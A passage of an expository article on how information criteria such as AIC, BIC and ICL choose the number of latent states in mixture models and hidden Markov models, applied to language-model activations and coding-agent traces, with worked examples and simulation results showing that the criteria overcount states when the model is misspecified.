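# Choosing how many latent states to report when segmenting model activations or agent behaviour

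## Latent states and the criteria that count them

When a language model reads or writes text, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at every position. A language model that works as an agent with access to tools also leaves a trace, which is a record of its steps in order, such as opening a file, changing it and running the tests. There are too many activations and traces to read through, so researchers often summarise them by sorting the entries into a handful of categories that they cannot observe directly. Statisticians call these categories latent states, and they call the number of them, K, the order of the statistical model.

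An analyst can fit models with one, two, three or more latent states to the same activations, and every fit produces something that looks like a segmentation. To choose which number of states to report, many analysts use an information criterion, a score that adds a penalty for parameters to a measure of misfit, and pick the model with the lowest score. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, chose four states this way for the sentence-by-sentence activations of eight language models, and interpreted them as phases of reasoning. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, used the same kind of score on pairs of models, one of each pair specially trained to reason. Whether a number of states chosen this way counts anything real depends on the data, what the latent-state model assumes,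 what the score estimates and what the analyst wants the number for.

### Mixtures, hidden Markov models and switching linear models

The simplest of the models is the mixture model, in which each observation comes from one of K distributions, independently of the other observations. In a Gaussian mixture each distribution is a bell-shaped cloud with a centre $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which describes how wide the cloud is and which way it tilts. The weight $\eta_k$ is the share of observations that the cloud produces, and the density of an observation $x$ is

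$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

Even here, "the number of components" needs a careful definition. Any mixture of three components is also a mixture of four, since one can add a fourth with weight zero or list one of the three twice. Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, therefore define the true order as the smallest K for which all the components differ and all the weights are positive. In their example, which uses a standard set of enzyme measurements, a three-component fit has one large component with weight 0.61. When they fitted four components under one prior, the large component split into two with weights 0.38 and 0.23. Under another prior, the fourth component had weight 0.012 and covered the largest observations. The fitted curves were very similar in all three cases, although the components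 were quite different.

A mixture model ignores the order of the observations, so it loses most of what is interesting about a trace. A coding agent, for example, may alternate between searching a code base and editing it. The individual steps are easy to label. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) used a rule-based parser to turn 143,209 traces into actions such as repository search, file editing and test execution. But during a spell of editing the agent still opens a file now and then, so the action at one step is only a noisy sign of whether the agent is searching or editing.

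A hidden Markov model (HMM) separates the two. It has a transition matrix, which holds the probability of moving from each latent state to each other one, and K emission distributions, one for the observations within each state. It also needs a distribution for the state at the first step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent behaves like this:

| Current state | Next: searching | Next: editing | Read | Write | Test |
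|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Editing | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

In the long run this agent spends two thirds of its steps searching, so a read step seen on its own has an 88% probability of coming from the searching state. If the read step falls between two writes, the same numbers give a 74% probability that the agent was editing during that step. A mixture model could not make this distinction because it cannot use neighbouring steps.

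The model gets this power from two strong assumptions, which *Uncovering ecological state dynamics with hidden Markov models* (McClintock, Langrock and colleagues, 2020) sets out for ecologists, who use HMMs to infer what an animal is doing from its movements. The first, the Markov property, is that the next state depends only on the current one. The second, conditional independence, is that each observation depends only on the state at that step. Because of the Markov property, if $a$ is the probability of staying in a state, the average stay lasts $1/(1-a)$ steps, which is 10 for searching and 5 for editing, but the most likely length is always one step. This may well not be true of real spells of work.

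*AutoSpec* (2026) has a full-size version of the example. It mapped 114,662 tool calls, made by eight coding agents trying to prove software correct, to five symbols and fitted an HMM with five states. One state produced file reads 94.4% of the time. Another was a mixed drafting state, with 51.3% writes, 22.3% reads and 17.3% builds. One agent stayed in this state for about five calls on average and another for more than 400. *AutoSpec* chose K = 5 without an information criterion, because it was the largest model that came out the same from different random starting points. Further states mostly split the phases in which agents queried the programming language's server.

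For activations, conditional independence is hard to believe, because the vector at one sentence usually resembles the vector at the sentence before. A switching linear model relaxes it. Each latent state has its own linear rule for how the next observation follows from the last:

$$x_{t+1} = A_k x_t + b_k + e_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $k$ is the latent state at that step. Each state has its own matrix $A_k$ and constant shift $b_k$, and $e_t$ is Gaussian noise whose covariance matrix also depends on the state. Harrasse and colleagues use a compressed copy of the activation at the last token (word fragment) of the $t$-th sentence of a model's reasoning as $x_t$. States in such a model differ in how the activations move, so two states can occupy the same region if the vectors drift through it in different directions. *Recurrent switching linear dynamical systems*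 (2016) uses "switching linear dynamical system" only when the continuous variable $x_t$ is also hidden, and "autoregressive HMM" for the special case in which the analyst observes it. The equation above is fitted to observed vectors, so it is an autoregressive HMM in this terminology.

### Fitting the model and decoding the states

To fit any of these models, the analyst looks for the parameters that maximise the likelihood, $L$, which is the probability the model gives to the observed data. For an HMM with K states and n steps, $L$ is a sum over $K^n$ possible state sequences. The forward algorithm computes this sum by moving through the data one step at a time and keeping only K running totals, so the computing time grows in proportion to n.

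Most of the AI studies then use expectation-maximisation (EM). EM starts from a guess at the parameters and computes the probability of each latent state at every step. It then re-estimates the parameters using those probabilities as weights, so a step with a 74% chance of being "editing" counts as 0.74 of an observation for the editing state and 0.26 for the searching state. It repeats these two calculations until the likelihood stops rising.

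EM can converge to a local maximum of the likelihood that is lower than the global one, so the usual remedy is to run it from many random starting points and keep the best result. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, used 150 random starts for every fit, with direct numerical maximisation in place of EM. *Using AIC and BIC for Model Selection*, a tutorial for the Python HMM library hmmlearn, also recommends several starts for each K. Selection criteria compare models using their maximised likelihoods, so a four-state model can lose to a three-state model only because its search stopped at a local maximum. A model with K+1 states can reproduce any K-state model by duplicating a state, so the true maximum cannot fall as K grows, and a drop in the fitted likelihood means that the search failed.

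After obtaining the parameters, the analyst decodes the states. The Viterbi algorithm finds the single most probable sequence of states for the whole trace. A common alternative, which Harrasse and colleagues use, picks the most probable state at each step separately. The two methods usually agree but can differ near a switch between states.

The analyst names the states after fitting the model. McClintock and colleagues fitted a two-state HMM to the number of feeding lunges a blue whale made in each of 53 dives. The estimated rates were 0.05 and 2.82 lunges per dive, so they called the states "low" and "high" feeding activity. They set K = 2 in advance, so the fit doesn't show how many levels of activity there are.

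### What AIC, BIC and ICL measure

The likelihood alone cannot choose K, since it keeps rising as states are added. Information criteria correct for this with a charge for parameters. Write $p$ for the number of free parameters, $n$ for the number of observations and $\hat{s}$ for the decoded state sequence. Then

$$\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2p$$

$$\text{BIC} = -2\log L + p\log n$$

$$\text{ICL} = -2\log L(x, \hat{s}) + p\log n$$

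where $L(x, \hat{s})$ is the joint likelihood of the data and the decoded states. AIC and BIC look like two settings of one dial, but they come from different questions.

AIC, the Akaike information criterion, estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data. A fitted model matches its own sample better than it matches fresh data from the same source, so $\log L$ overstates how well the model will predict. Akaike showed that, for large samples and under regularity conditions, $\log L$ is too high by $p$ on average. Subtracting $p$ from $\log L$ and multiplying by −2 gives AIC. The K with the lowest AIC gives the model estimated to assign the highest probability to new data.

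Schwarz (1978) derived BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* by asking which of several models is most probable given the data. The answer depends on the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the model's possible parameter values, weighted by their prior plausibility. A model with many parameters has a low average unless the data support it strongly, because most of its parameter settings fit poorly. For large samples, Schwarz approximated the logarithm of this average by its leading terms, which do not depend on the prior weights. These are $\log L - \tfrac{p}{2}\log n$, and multiplying by −2 gives BIC. Its penalty is heavier than AIC's when there are eight or more observations.

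ICL, the integrated completed likelihood, is for clustering. *Estimation and Model Selection for Model-Based Clustering with the Conditional Classification Likelihood* (2012) recounts how Biernacki and colleagues repeated Schwarz's derivation with the states included as if they were part of the data. The effect is easiest to see by splitting the joint likelihood into the likelihood of the data and the probability of the decoded states given the data:

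$$\text{ICL} = \text{BIC} - 2\log P(\hat{s} \mid x).$$

If every observation clearly belongs to one state, $P(\hat{s} \mid x)$ is close to 1 and ICL nearly equals BIC. If the states overlap and many assignments are uncertain, the extra term is large. For mixtures, Celeux and colleagues write this term as an entropy, which measures uncertainty. It ranges from zero to $n\log K$, its value when every observation is equally likely to belong to any component. ICL therefore favours well-separated states and can miss real states whose observations look alike.

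*Model-based Clustering* (2018) points out that AIC and BIC don't take the purpose of grouping into account. If two heavily overlapping clouds describe the shape of the data better than one, the second cloud counts as an improvement, even if no one could tell which observation belongs to which.

The derivations of AIC and BIC may also not apply here. Both assume that the true process is among the candidates, or close to one of them, and that the best-fitting parameters are unique. The second assumption fails when a model has more states than the process, just as a three-component mixture can be written as a four-component one in more than one way. BIC nonetheless finds the true order of a mixture in large samples under fairly mild conditions. The theory for HMMs is less developed, and Dupont, Marcoux and colleagues (2024), in *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models*, warn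 that nobody has yet derived a justification for using AIC or BIC to choose K in them. People use the criteria anyway, mostly because they need little computation and the alternatives also have problems.

### Counting parameters, and a worked example

The penalty depends on $p$, so the analyst has to count parameters correctly. One example is an HMM with $K$ states, each with an unrestricted Gaussian emission distribution over vectors of $d$ numbers.

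- The transition matrix has K rows that each sum to one, which leaves K(K−1) free numbers.
- Each state has a mean with $d$ numbers and a symmetric covariance matrix with $d(d+1)/2$.
- The initial distribution adds K−1 if the analyst estimates it separately. It adds nothing if the chain starts from its long-run proportions, as Pohle and colleagues assume.

With the last option the total is

$$p = K(K-1) + K\left(d + \frac{d(d+1)}{2}\right).$$

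A Gaussian mixture has $K-1$ weights in place of the $K(K-1)$ transition probabilities. A switching linear model adds a $d \times d$ matrix for each state, so Harrasse and colleagues count $K(K-1) + K(d^2 + d + d(d+1)/2)$ parameters.

The covariance and rule matrices dominate the parameter count once $d$ is more than a few. Carson and Reisizadeh reduced their activations to 40 dimensions before fitting a Gaussian mixture. With unrestricted covariances, each additional component adds 861 parameters. They had roughly 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions, so BIC favours a fifth component only if it raises the log-likelihood by about 4,560, which is only 0.11 per transition. Under AIC the required gain is 0.02 per transition. More data lowers the required gain per transition, because the total penalty grows only with the logarithm of $n$ under BIC and does not grow at all under AIC.

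Suppose an analyst has 500 steps from the searching-and-editing agent, each described by two numbers (say, a compressed activation), and fits Gaussian HMMs with one to five states. The likelihoods below are invented, and the scores are calculated from them using the formulas, with $\log 500 \approx 6.21$.

| K | p | log L | log L with decoded states | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
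| 1 | 5 | −2,100 | −2,100 | 4,210 | 4,231 | 4,231 |
| 2 | 12 | −1,800 | −1,820 | 3,624 | 3,675 | **3,715** |
| 3 | 21 | −1,765 | −1,825 | 3,572 | **3,661** | 3,781 |
| 4 | 32 | −1,750 | −1,860 | **3,564** | 3,699 | 3,919 |
| 5 | 45 | −1,744 | −1,890 | 3,578 | 3,768 | 4,060 |

On the same data and the same fits, AIC is lowest at four states, BIC at three and ICL at two. Going from two states to three adds nine parameters and raises the log-likelihood by 35. AIC's penalty is one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, or 9 in all, which is well below the gain. BIC's penalty is half of 6.21 per parameter, or about 28 in all, so the gain exceeds it by only 7. ICL uses the log-likelihood that includes the decoded states, which falls by 5 because the third state improves the description of the data but makes the assignments less certain, as it might if it split "searching" into two overlapping states.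 Adding a fourth state raises the log-likelihood by only 15 for eleven more parameters, which is more than AIC's penalty of 11 but far less than BIC's of about 34.

None of the three is wrong. Four states is a reasonable choice for predicting the agent's next activation, and two is reasonable for cutting the trace into segments that a reader could tell apart. The table doesn't establish how many kinds of activity the agent really has.

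### Three uses of a hidden Markov model

How much that last question matters depends on what the HMM is used for. Pohle and colleagues distinguish three uses, and the choice of K matters differently in each.

An HMM used for forecasting doesn't need states that correspond to anything real. Pohle and colleagues give the example of share returns. It is not reasonable to think that the market has a finite number of states, but an HMM can still forecast returns well. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*. They model whether a language model answers correctly over a long session, where one failure may make the next more likely, and they choose the number of states, K, by how much probability the fitted model gives to held-out outcomes. Their latent states have no predefined physical meaning, and the reliability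 estimate does not require one. If K = 3 predicts better than K = 2, then three is the right choice, even if the third state only compensates for something the model leaves out.

In classification, the analyst knows the states beforehand. In speech recognition, the classic case, people label a set of recordings, and the HMM learns what each label sounds like and then labels new recordings. For a coding agent, people would first label a set of steps as searching or editing. K is then the number of labels, so the analyst doesn't need a criterion to choose it.

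The third use is to learn about the process that generated the data, without deciding in advance what the states are. This is the only use in which the number of states is itself a finding. Saying that a model's reasoning passes through four phases makes a claim about the model, which can be false in a way that a forecasting model's K cannot. Pohle and colleagues consider this the hardest setting for choosing K, partly because AIC and BIC tend to add states to account for structure that the fitted model omits, and they doubt that any formal method will give sensible numbers in every case.

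Much of the work on activations is of this third kind but uses evidence of the first. Carson and Reisizadeh report that AIC and BIC suggest K = 4, and also cite computational tractability as a reason not to use more states. They interpret the four states as phases such as systematic decomposition, answer synthesis, exploration and perhaps failure loops. They computed the criteria for a mixture model fitted to the residuals of a single linear rule that predicts each activation from the previous one, then used the same K in a switching linear model. On held-out traces, the four-state switching model explained about 68% of the variance in the next activation, against 51% for the single linear rule. This is good evidence for more than one state, but because the comparison is with K = 1, it does little to show whether there are three, four or six phases.

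## Why AIC and BIC add states when the model is wrong

A model is misspecified when the true process lies outside the fitted family for every number of states K. Latent-state models of activations are almost certainly misspecified, because we have no reason to expect the vectors within a state to be exactly Gaussian, or the next state to depend only on the current one. Adding a state then nearly always brings the fitted model a little closer to the true process, even when that process has no further states. Whether the extra state improves AIC or BIC depends largely on how much data the analyst has.

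### How much a state has to gain

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far a model is from the truth. If $f_0$ is the true distribution and $f_K$ is the best model with K states, the divergence $D_K$ is the average of $\log f_0(x) - \log f_K(x)$ over data from $f_0$. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

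Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, start from a simple identity: the average negative log-likelihood per observation equals the KL divergence plus the entropy $H$ of the true distribution. Nobody knows $H$, but it is the same for every model. For a large number of observations $n$, then,

$$\log L_K \approx -n\,(D_K + H).$$

Adding one more state reduces the distance by $\delta = D_K - D_{K+1}$. The entropy cancels in the comparison, so the extra state raises the log-likelihood by about $n\delta$.

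This argument treats the observations as independent. For HMMs, *Asymptotic properties of the maximum likelihood estimation in misspecified hidden Markov models* (2011) shows that if the process is ergodic (roughly, if its long-run averages settle down), the log-likelihood per step converges to a limit that measures the distance from the truth, up to a constant. The fitted parameters converge to those that minimise this distance. In an HMM, $\delta$ is therefore the average gain per step in predicting the next observation from all the earlier ones.

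The extra state also adds $\Delta p$ parameters. BIC falls when twice the gain in log-likelihood is larger than $\Delta p \log n$, that is, when

$$\delta > \frac{\Delta p\,\log n}{2n}.$$

For AIC the condition is $\delta > \Delta p / n$. In both conditions, the left side depends only on the process and the family of models, so it stays fixed as $n$ grows, while the right side shrinks towards zero. Any state that helps at all will therefore pass both criteria once $n$ is large enough.

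In an HMM over 10-dimensional vectors with unrestricted covariance matrices, a fifth state adds 10 parameters for its mean, 55 for its covariance matrix and 8 for the larger transition matrix, so $\Delta p = 73$.

| Observations | Total gain in log L that BIC requires | Gain per observation, BIC | Gain per observation, AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 252 | 0.25 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 336 | 0.034 | 0.0073 |
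| 100,000 | 420 | 0.0042 | 0.00073 |
| 1,000,000 | 504 | 0.0005 | 0.00007 |

With 1,000 observations, BIC adds the fifth state only if it makes a typical observation about 29% more probable. With 100,000, the required increase is 0.4%, and with a million it is 0.05%. A million activations isn't unusual, since a thousand texts of a thousand tokens each produce that many at a single layer.

A small misspecification can produce gains of this size. Suppose half of the observations belong to one state, whose distribution has a skewness of 0.35. (An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2.) By a standard approximation, the divergence from the nearest Gaussian is a twelfth of the squared skewness, or about 0.01 nats. Splitting the state into two Gaussians can recover most of that, a gain of nearly 0.005 nats per observation when averaged over the whole data set. BIC would reject the split at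 10,000 observations and probably accept it at 100,000 or soon after.

Later states usually gain less than earlier ones, so K climbs slowly as the threshold falls. In this example, each tenfold increase in data lowers the threshold by a factor of about eight. If each new state gained half as much as the one before it, that drop would add about three states.

Choi and colleagues show this increase on real data. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to the velocities of galaxies in the Shapley supercluster, using subsets of 40, 120, 400, 1,200 and 4,000 galaxies. The number of components that AIC and BIC selected rose with subset size. All the subsets came from the same supercluster, so the rise is hard to explain as a change in the number of galaxy groups.

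When the family is correct, $\delta$ is zero once K reaches the true number of states, and a further state can improve the fit only by matching noise in the sample. Under standard large-sample theory, this raises the log-likelihood by about $\Delta p / 2$ on average, however large $n$ is. BIC's penalty grows with $n$, so it eventually rules out the extra state, but AIC's penalty stays fixed at $\Delta p$, so there is some chance that AIC will still add a state even with unlimited data.

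### Eight simulations with two true states

The formula doesn't give the size of $\delta$ for the kinds of error that real models have. To investigate this, Pohle and colleagues simulated data with two states and fitted models that each left something out. Their running example was an animal's movement, observed as the distance travelled at each step. In the baseline process, one state produced short distances (mean 0.5) and the other longer ones (mean 4), both drawn from gamma distributions, a flexible family for positive numbers. The animal switched states with probability 0.1 at each step.

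They changed one feature of this process in each of seven scenarios and used an eighth, in which the fitted model was correct, as a benchmark. For each scenario they generated 100 data sets of 5,000 observations and fitted ordinary gamma HMMs with two to five states to each data set. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of data sets in which each criterion selected two, three, four and five states, in that order.

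| Scenario | What the fitted model left out | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outliers | Errors between 10 and 20 added to 0.5% of observations | 0 / 47 / 49 / 4 | 30 / 70 / 0 / 0 | 58 / 42 / 0 / 0 |
| 2. Wrong emission distribution | A heavier tail in state 2 than a gamma distribution has | 0 / 27 / 60 / 13 | 0 / 100 / 0 / 0 | 26 / 71 / 3 / 0 |
| 3. Variation over time | Switching probabilities that depend on the time of day | 0 / 0 / 57 / 43 | 14 / 84 / 2 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
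| 4. Individual differences | Ten animals, each with its own mean in state 2 | 3 / 13 / 77 / 7 | 79 / 15 / 6 / 0 | 96 / 1 / 3 / 0 |
| 5. Non-geometric stays | Poisson lengths of stay in one state | 0 / 14 / 74 / 12 | 0 / 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 6. Longer memory | Switching that depends on the last two states | 0 / 1 / 90 / 9 | 2 / 98 / 0 / 0 | 92 / 2 / 3 / 3 |
| 7. Dependence within states | Means that drift slowly from step to step | 0 / 0 / 28 / 72 | 5 / 95 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
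| 8. Benchmark | Nothing | 37 / 43 / 20 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 |

BIC selected two states in every benchmark run. In six of the seven misspecified scenarios, it selected more than two in at least 70% of runs. This happened in every run when the emission distribution was wrong or when the time spent in a state did not follow the geometric distribution that the Markov property implies. When BIC selected too many states, it almost always selected three.

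A third state adds six parameters to this model, so at 5,000 observations BIC selects it if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 26, or 0.005 nats per observation. In the runs with a heavy tail or Poisson stays, the increase was evidently larger than that every time. In the runs with individual differences it was usually smaller, since the animals' means in the second state varied by only about 15%, and BIC chose the correct number of states in 79% of them. This is weak evidence that BIC tolerates individual differences in general, because the threshold per observation would be lower in a larger data set with the same differences.

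AIC did much worse, selecting too many states in 63% of runs even in the benchmark. It accepts a third state if the log-likelihood rises by more than six, which under standard theory should happen by chance only about 6% of the time. The actual rate is probably so much higher because the theory assumes a unique best fit. A surplus state has no correct location, so the search can place it at any bump in the sample, and fitting the best of many bumps often raises the log-likelihood by more than six.

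The study design favours ICL, which appears to perform best. The smallest number of states it could choose was two, the true number, so it could not choose too few. The two true emission distributions were also far apart, which is the situation ICL is designed for. ICL chose too many states mainly with the outliers and the heavy tail, where the extra state was also well separated from the others.

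The seventh scenario is probably the closest to activations, because it breaks conditional independence. There AIC selected five states, the maximum allowed, in 72% of runs, and would presumably have selected more without that limit. A switching linear model should need fewer extra states here, but it can still be wrong in other ways, for example if the true rule within a state is not linear.

Pohle and colleagues stress that the results depend on how severe each violation is, and that BIC would have chosen too many states less often if the outliers had been less extreme. But real data tend to have several violations at once, and small ones can add up. They expected three or four kinds of behaviour in their muskox recordings, but both AIC and BIC selected the nine-state model, the largest they tried.

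### How a third state fills in missing structure

In the second scenario, the distances in state 2 came from a distribution with a heavy right tail. No single gamma distribution has this shape, but a mixture of a narrow and a wide gamma distribution comes close. A two-state HMM could use such a mixture for state 2. The simulation instead fits HMMs with one gamma distribution per state, and the three-state version contains this mixture model as a special case.

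Pohle and colleagues build the three-state model by keeping state 1 and splitting state 2 into a narrow state and a wide state. Here $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of staying in real states 1 and 2, respectively, and $w$ is the weight of the narrow distribution. From state 1, the animal moves to the narrow state with probability $w(1-a)$ and to the wide one with probability $(1-w)(1-a)$. From either half of state 2, it returns to state 1 with probability $1-b$, and its next step is in the narrow state with probability $wb$ or in the wide one with probability $(1-w)b$.

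With both staying probabilities at 0.9 and an invented weight of $w = 0.7$, the transition matrix is:

| Current state | Next: state 1 | Next: state 2, narrow | Next: state 2, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| State 2, narrow | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| State 2, wide | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

Whenever the animal is in state 2, the distance at each step comes from either the narrow or the wide distribution, chosen at random each time. The last two rows are identical because that choice doesn't affect what happens next. This three-state HMM and the two-state HMM with a mixture give the same probability to every possible data set, so no amount of data could distinguish them by fit. A reader who sees only the three-state output might call the wide state "sprinting", although the process has no such state.

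In the fifth scenario, the HMM is wrong about how long the animal stays in a state. The most likely stay in a single HMM state is one step, but the simulated animal's stays in one of its states followed a Poisson distribution that peaks at a longer length. Adding a second copy of that state, with the same emission distribution, can fix most of this mismatch. If the animal enters the first copy, moves to the second, and can leave only from there, each stay is the sum of two waiting times, so very short stays become rare.

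The numbers below are for an invented process in which each stay lasts one step plus a Poisson-distributed number of steps with mean three, so the average stay is four steps. The single state ends with probability 0.25 at each step. The two copies each end with probability 0.5 at each step, which gives the same average stay.

| Length of stay in steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
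| True process | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| One state | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Two copies in a row | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Longer chains of copies come closer still, and with enough copies an HMM can approximate any distribution of stay lengths to any desired accuracy. Adding a state can therefore always improve the fit, and AIC selected four or five states in 86% of runs.

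The published estimates confirm that the third state in the fitted models copies state 1. Its average mean was 0.465 and its average shape 0.719, close to state 1's values of 0.5 and 0.7. But according to the description of the simulation, the Poisson stays were in state 2, the one with long distances. The labels may have been swapped somewhere, but in either case the fitted models used two states for one behaviour.

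Sometimes adding states does stop improving the fit. In the sixth scenario, the next state depended on the last two. The animal left a state with probability 0.05 if it had just entered and 0.25 if it had stayed longer. This process is equivalent to an ordinary Markov chain over pairs of current and previous states. Two states give four pairs, so a four-state HMM is exactly right and a fifth state adds nothing. AIC selected four states in 90% of runs. BIC selected three in 98%, presumably because the fourth improved the fit too little at this sample size to offset the penalty for its eight parameters, and with more data it should select four. Both criteria selected more states than the two behaviours in the simulation, and the third state in the fitted models, with a mean distance of 2.0 on average, corresponds to neither behaviour.

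Some surplus states are also easier to notice than others. Dupont and colleagues distinguish states that the process rarely visits from states whose emission distributions overlap with another's. The outlier scenario produces the rarely visited kind, a state with a mean of about 16 that covers 25 of the 5,000 observations. This extra state keeps the outliers from distorting the estimates for the real states. The true mean of state 2 was 4, and the three-state model estimated it as 3.99, while the two-state model estimated 4.11. Someone who wants accurate emission distributions or good forecasts may reasonably prefer the three-state model here, even if they believe the process has only two states.

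### A Bayesian posterior on K has the same trouble

BIC is a large-sample approximation to a Bayesian calculation. An analyst can instead do the calculation in full by putting a prior on K, the number of components, and reporting its whole posterior distribution. If the mixture model's components are correctly specified, this posterior concentrates on the true number as data accumulate.

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that it fails under any misspecification of the components, however slight. Their theorem concerns independent observations from a distribution $f_0$ that is not a finite mixture of the chosen component family. Under the assumptions below, for every finite number $k$,

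$$\Pr(K = k \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty,$$

with probability one. The posterior does not settle on a number that is somewhat too large. It leaves every number behind eventually.

The theorem needs four conditions:

- **The prior reaches the truth.** It must give positive probability to mixtures within any KL distance of $f_0$, however small. This requires that mixtures with enough components can approximate $f_0$ as closely as one likes.
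- **The family is continuous.** Similar parameters must give similar component distributions.
- **The family is identifiable.** Two different sets of components and weights must not produce the same mixture.
- **The family has degenerate limits.** If a component's parameters run off towards the edge of their range, the component must become either arbitrarily flat or arbitrarily peaked.

Cai and colleagues show that Gaussians with free means and covariance matrices satisfy the last three requirements. The first holds for a wide range of true distributions. These requirements are milder than the usual ones in this literature, which often restrict the parameters to a bounded region.

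The proof has two steps. First, the prior gives positive probability to mixtures arbitrarily close to the true distribution $f_0$, so the posterior concentrates on mixtures close to $f_0$. Second, for each $k$, mixtures with $k$ or fewer components cannot get arbitrarily close to $f_0$. If they could, and their parameters stayed in a bounded region, $f_0$ would itself be a mixture of at most $k$ components, which contradicts the assumption that the model is wrong. If some parameters instead approached the edge of their range, the resulting flat or peaked components would prevent a close approximation. The posterior probability of $k$ or fewer components therefore goes to zero as data accumulate. In the threshold formula, $D_K$ is positive for every $K$ but approaches zero as $K$ grows, so adding states can always improve the fit further.

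An upper limit on K does not help. If the prior allows at most six components, the posterior typically concentrates on six, so the analyst learns only the limit that the prior imposed. Cai and colleagues confirmed this concentration at the limit with data from a mixture of two Laplace distributions, which have sharper peaks and heavier tails than Gaussians.

Their other experiments show how much data it takes for the posterior to favour too many components. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to between 50 and 10,000 observations generated from one or two components. When the components were Gaussian, the posterior concentrated on the right number. When they were Laplace, it shifted to higher numbers as the sample grew. The same happened when 99% of the data came from two Gaussians and 1% from a Laplace distribution. On gene-expression measurements from 3,008 mouse brain cells, the posterior matched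 the known number of groups at 100 cells and exceeded it as they added more. At most of these sample sizes the posterior was sharply concentrated, so an analyst could not have seen the problem from a single analysis.

Dirichlet process mixtures, which analysts often use to avoid fixing K, do not solve the problem either. They allow infinitely many components, and the analyst counts those that appear in the data. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, showed that this count does not concentrate on the true number even when the component family is correct. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) attributes this to the prior on how observations are allocated to components, and treats it as a separate problem from wrong component shapes.

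The theorem by Cai and colleagues covers mixtures, not HMMs, and gives no rate, so an analyst with 20,000 sentences cannot use it to determine whether the posterior already favours too many components. For HMMs, the evidence comes from the threshold formula and simulations. The theorem is consistent with BIC picking a sensible number in some cases, because at a given sample size the surplus components may not yet improve the fit enough to outweigh BIC's penalty for their parameters.

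### Letting the components be somewhat wrong

Later work mostly accepts the theorem. If no finite number of Gaussians is exactly right, the analyst can instead look for the smallest number that is right to within some tolerance. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior, which predates the theorem, is one way to do this. It raises the likelihood to the power $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$ for some chosen $\alpha$. The data then count as $n\alpha/(n+\alpha)$ observations, which is always less than $\alpha$, so the improvement in fit per observation needed to justify a new component no longer falls toward zero as $n$ grows.

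Li and Huggins (2024), in *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures*, found that the coarsened posterior can also select too many components. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to 10,000 observations from two equally large groups with skewed distributions. BIC selected more than two components. The coarsened posterior selected two when both groups were equally skewed, but when one was much more skewed than the other, it split the more skewed group. This happened because it sets a single tolerance for the whole mixture, and a Gaussian approximated that group much less well than the other.

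Their own criterion applies the tolerance to each component separately. It counts a component as a bad fit only if the observations assigned to it differ from its fitted distribution by more than a chosen amount, $\rho$, and then picks the smallest K with no bad fits. Li and Huggins prove that this finds the true number of groups in large samples if each real group is within $\rho$ of its fitted component and every smaller K fits clearly worse. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) extends the idea beyond mixtures and defines a form of consistency that likewise applies only to processes whose components are wrong by no more than a given amount.

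This is consistent with the theorem by Cai and colleagues because the analyst has specified how far a single group may depart from a Gaussian before it counts as two. The posterior on K was computed without that information, and the observations alone do not contain it, since one lopsided group and two overlapping Gaussian groups can have nearly the same distribution.

Choi and colleagues look for the simplest model whose KL divergence is within a chosen tolerance of the best candidate's, rather than for a true number of components. They recommend showing the answer for a range of tolerances. On the 4,000 galaxies, an ordinary Bayesian posterior favoured between 10 and 25 components. By their method, eight were enough to keep 99% of the improvement that the best mixture offered over a flat distribution.

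## When the criteria choose correctly or choose too few

AIC and BIC choose too many states when the model is wrong and the data set is large enough for the error to matter. When the model is right, BIC usually finds the true number of states given enough data, but with too little data it can choose too few. It can also choose too few when the model is wrong, especially if each state has many parameters. So an analyst who always removes a state or two to correct for overestimation by BIC will sometimes remove a real state.

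### Consistency in mixtures and HMMs

A criterion is consistent if its choice settles on the true number of states as data accumulate. Keribin (2000), in *Consistent Estimation of the Order of Mixture Models*, proved that BIC is consistent for mixtures under several conditions. The true distribution must be a finite mixture from the chosen family, the analyst must know an upper limit on K, and the parameters must lie in a bounded region. The component density must be smooth and have enough finite moments.

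The proof formalises the earlier argument that BIC's growing penalty eventually rules out an extra state, while AIC's fixed penalty may not. Keribin's technical conditions keep the gain in likelihood from fitting noise small enough for the argument to hold in mixture models.

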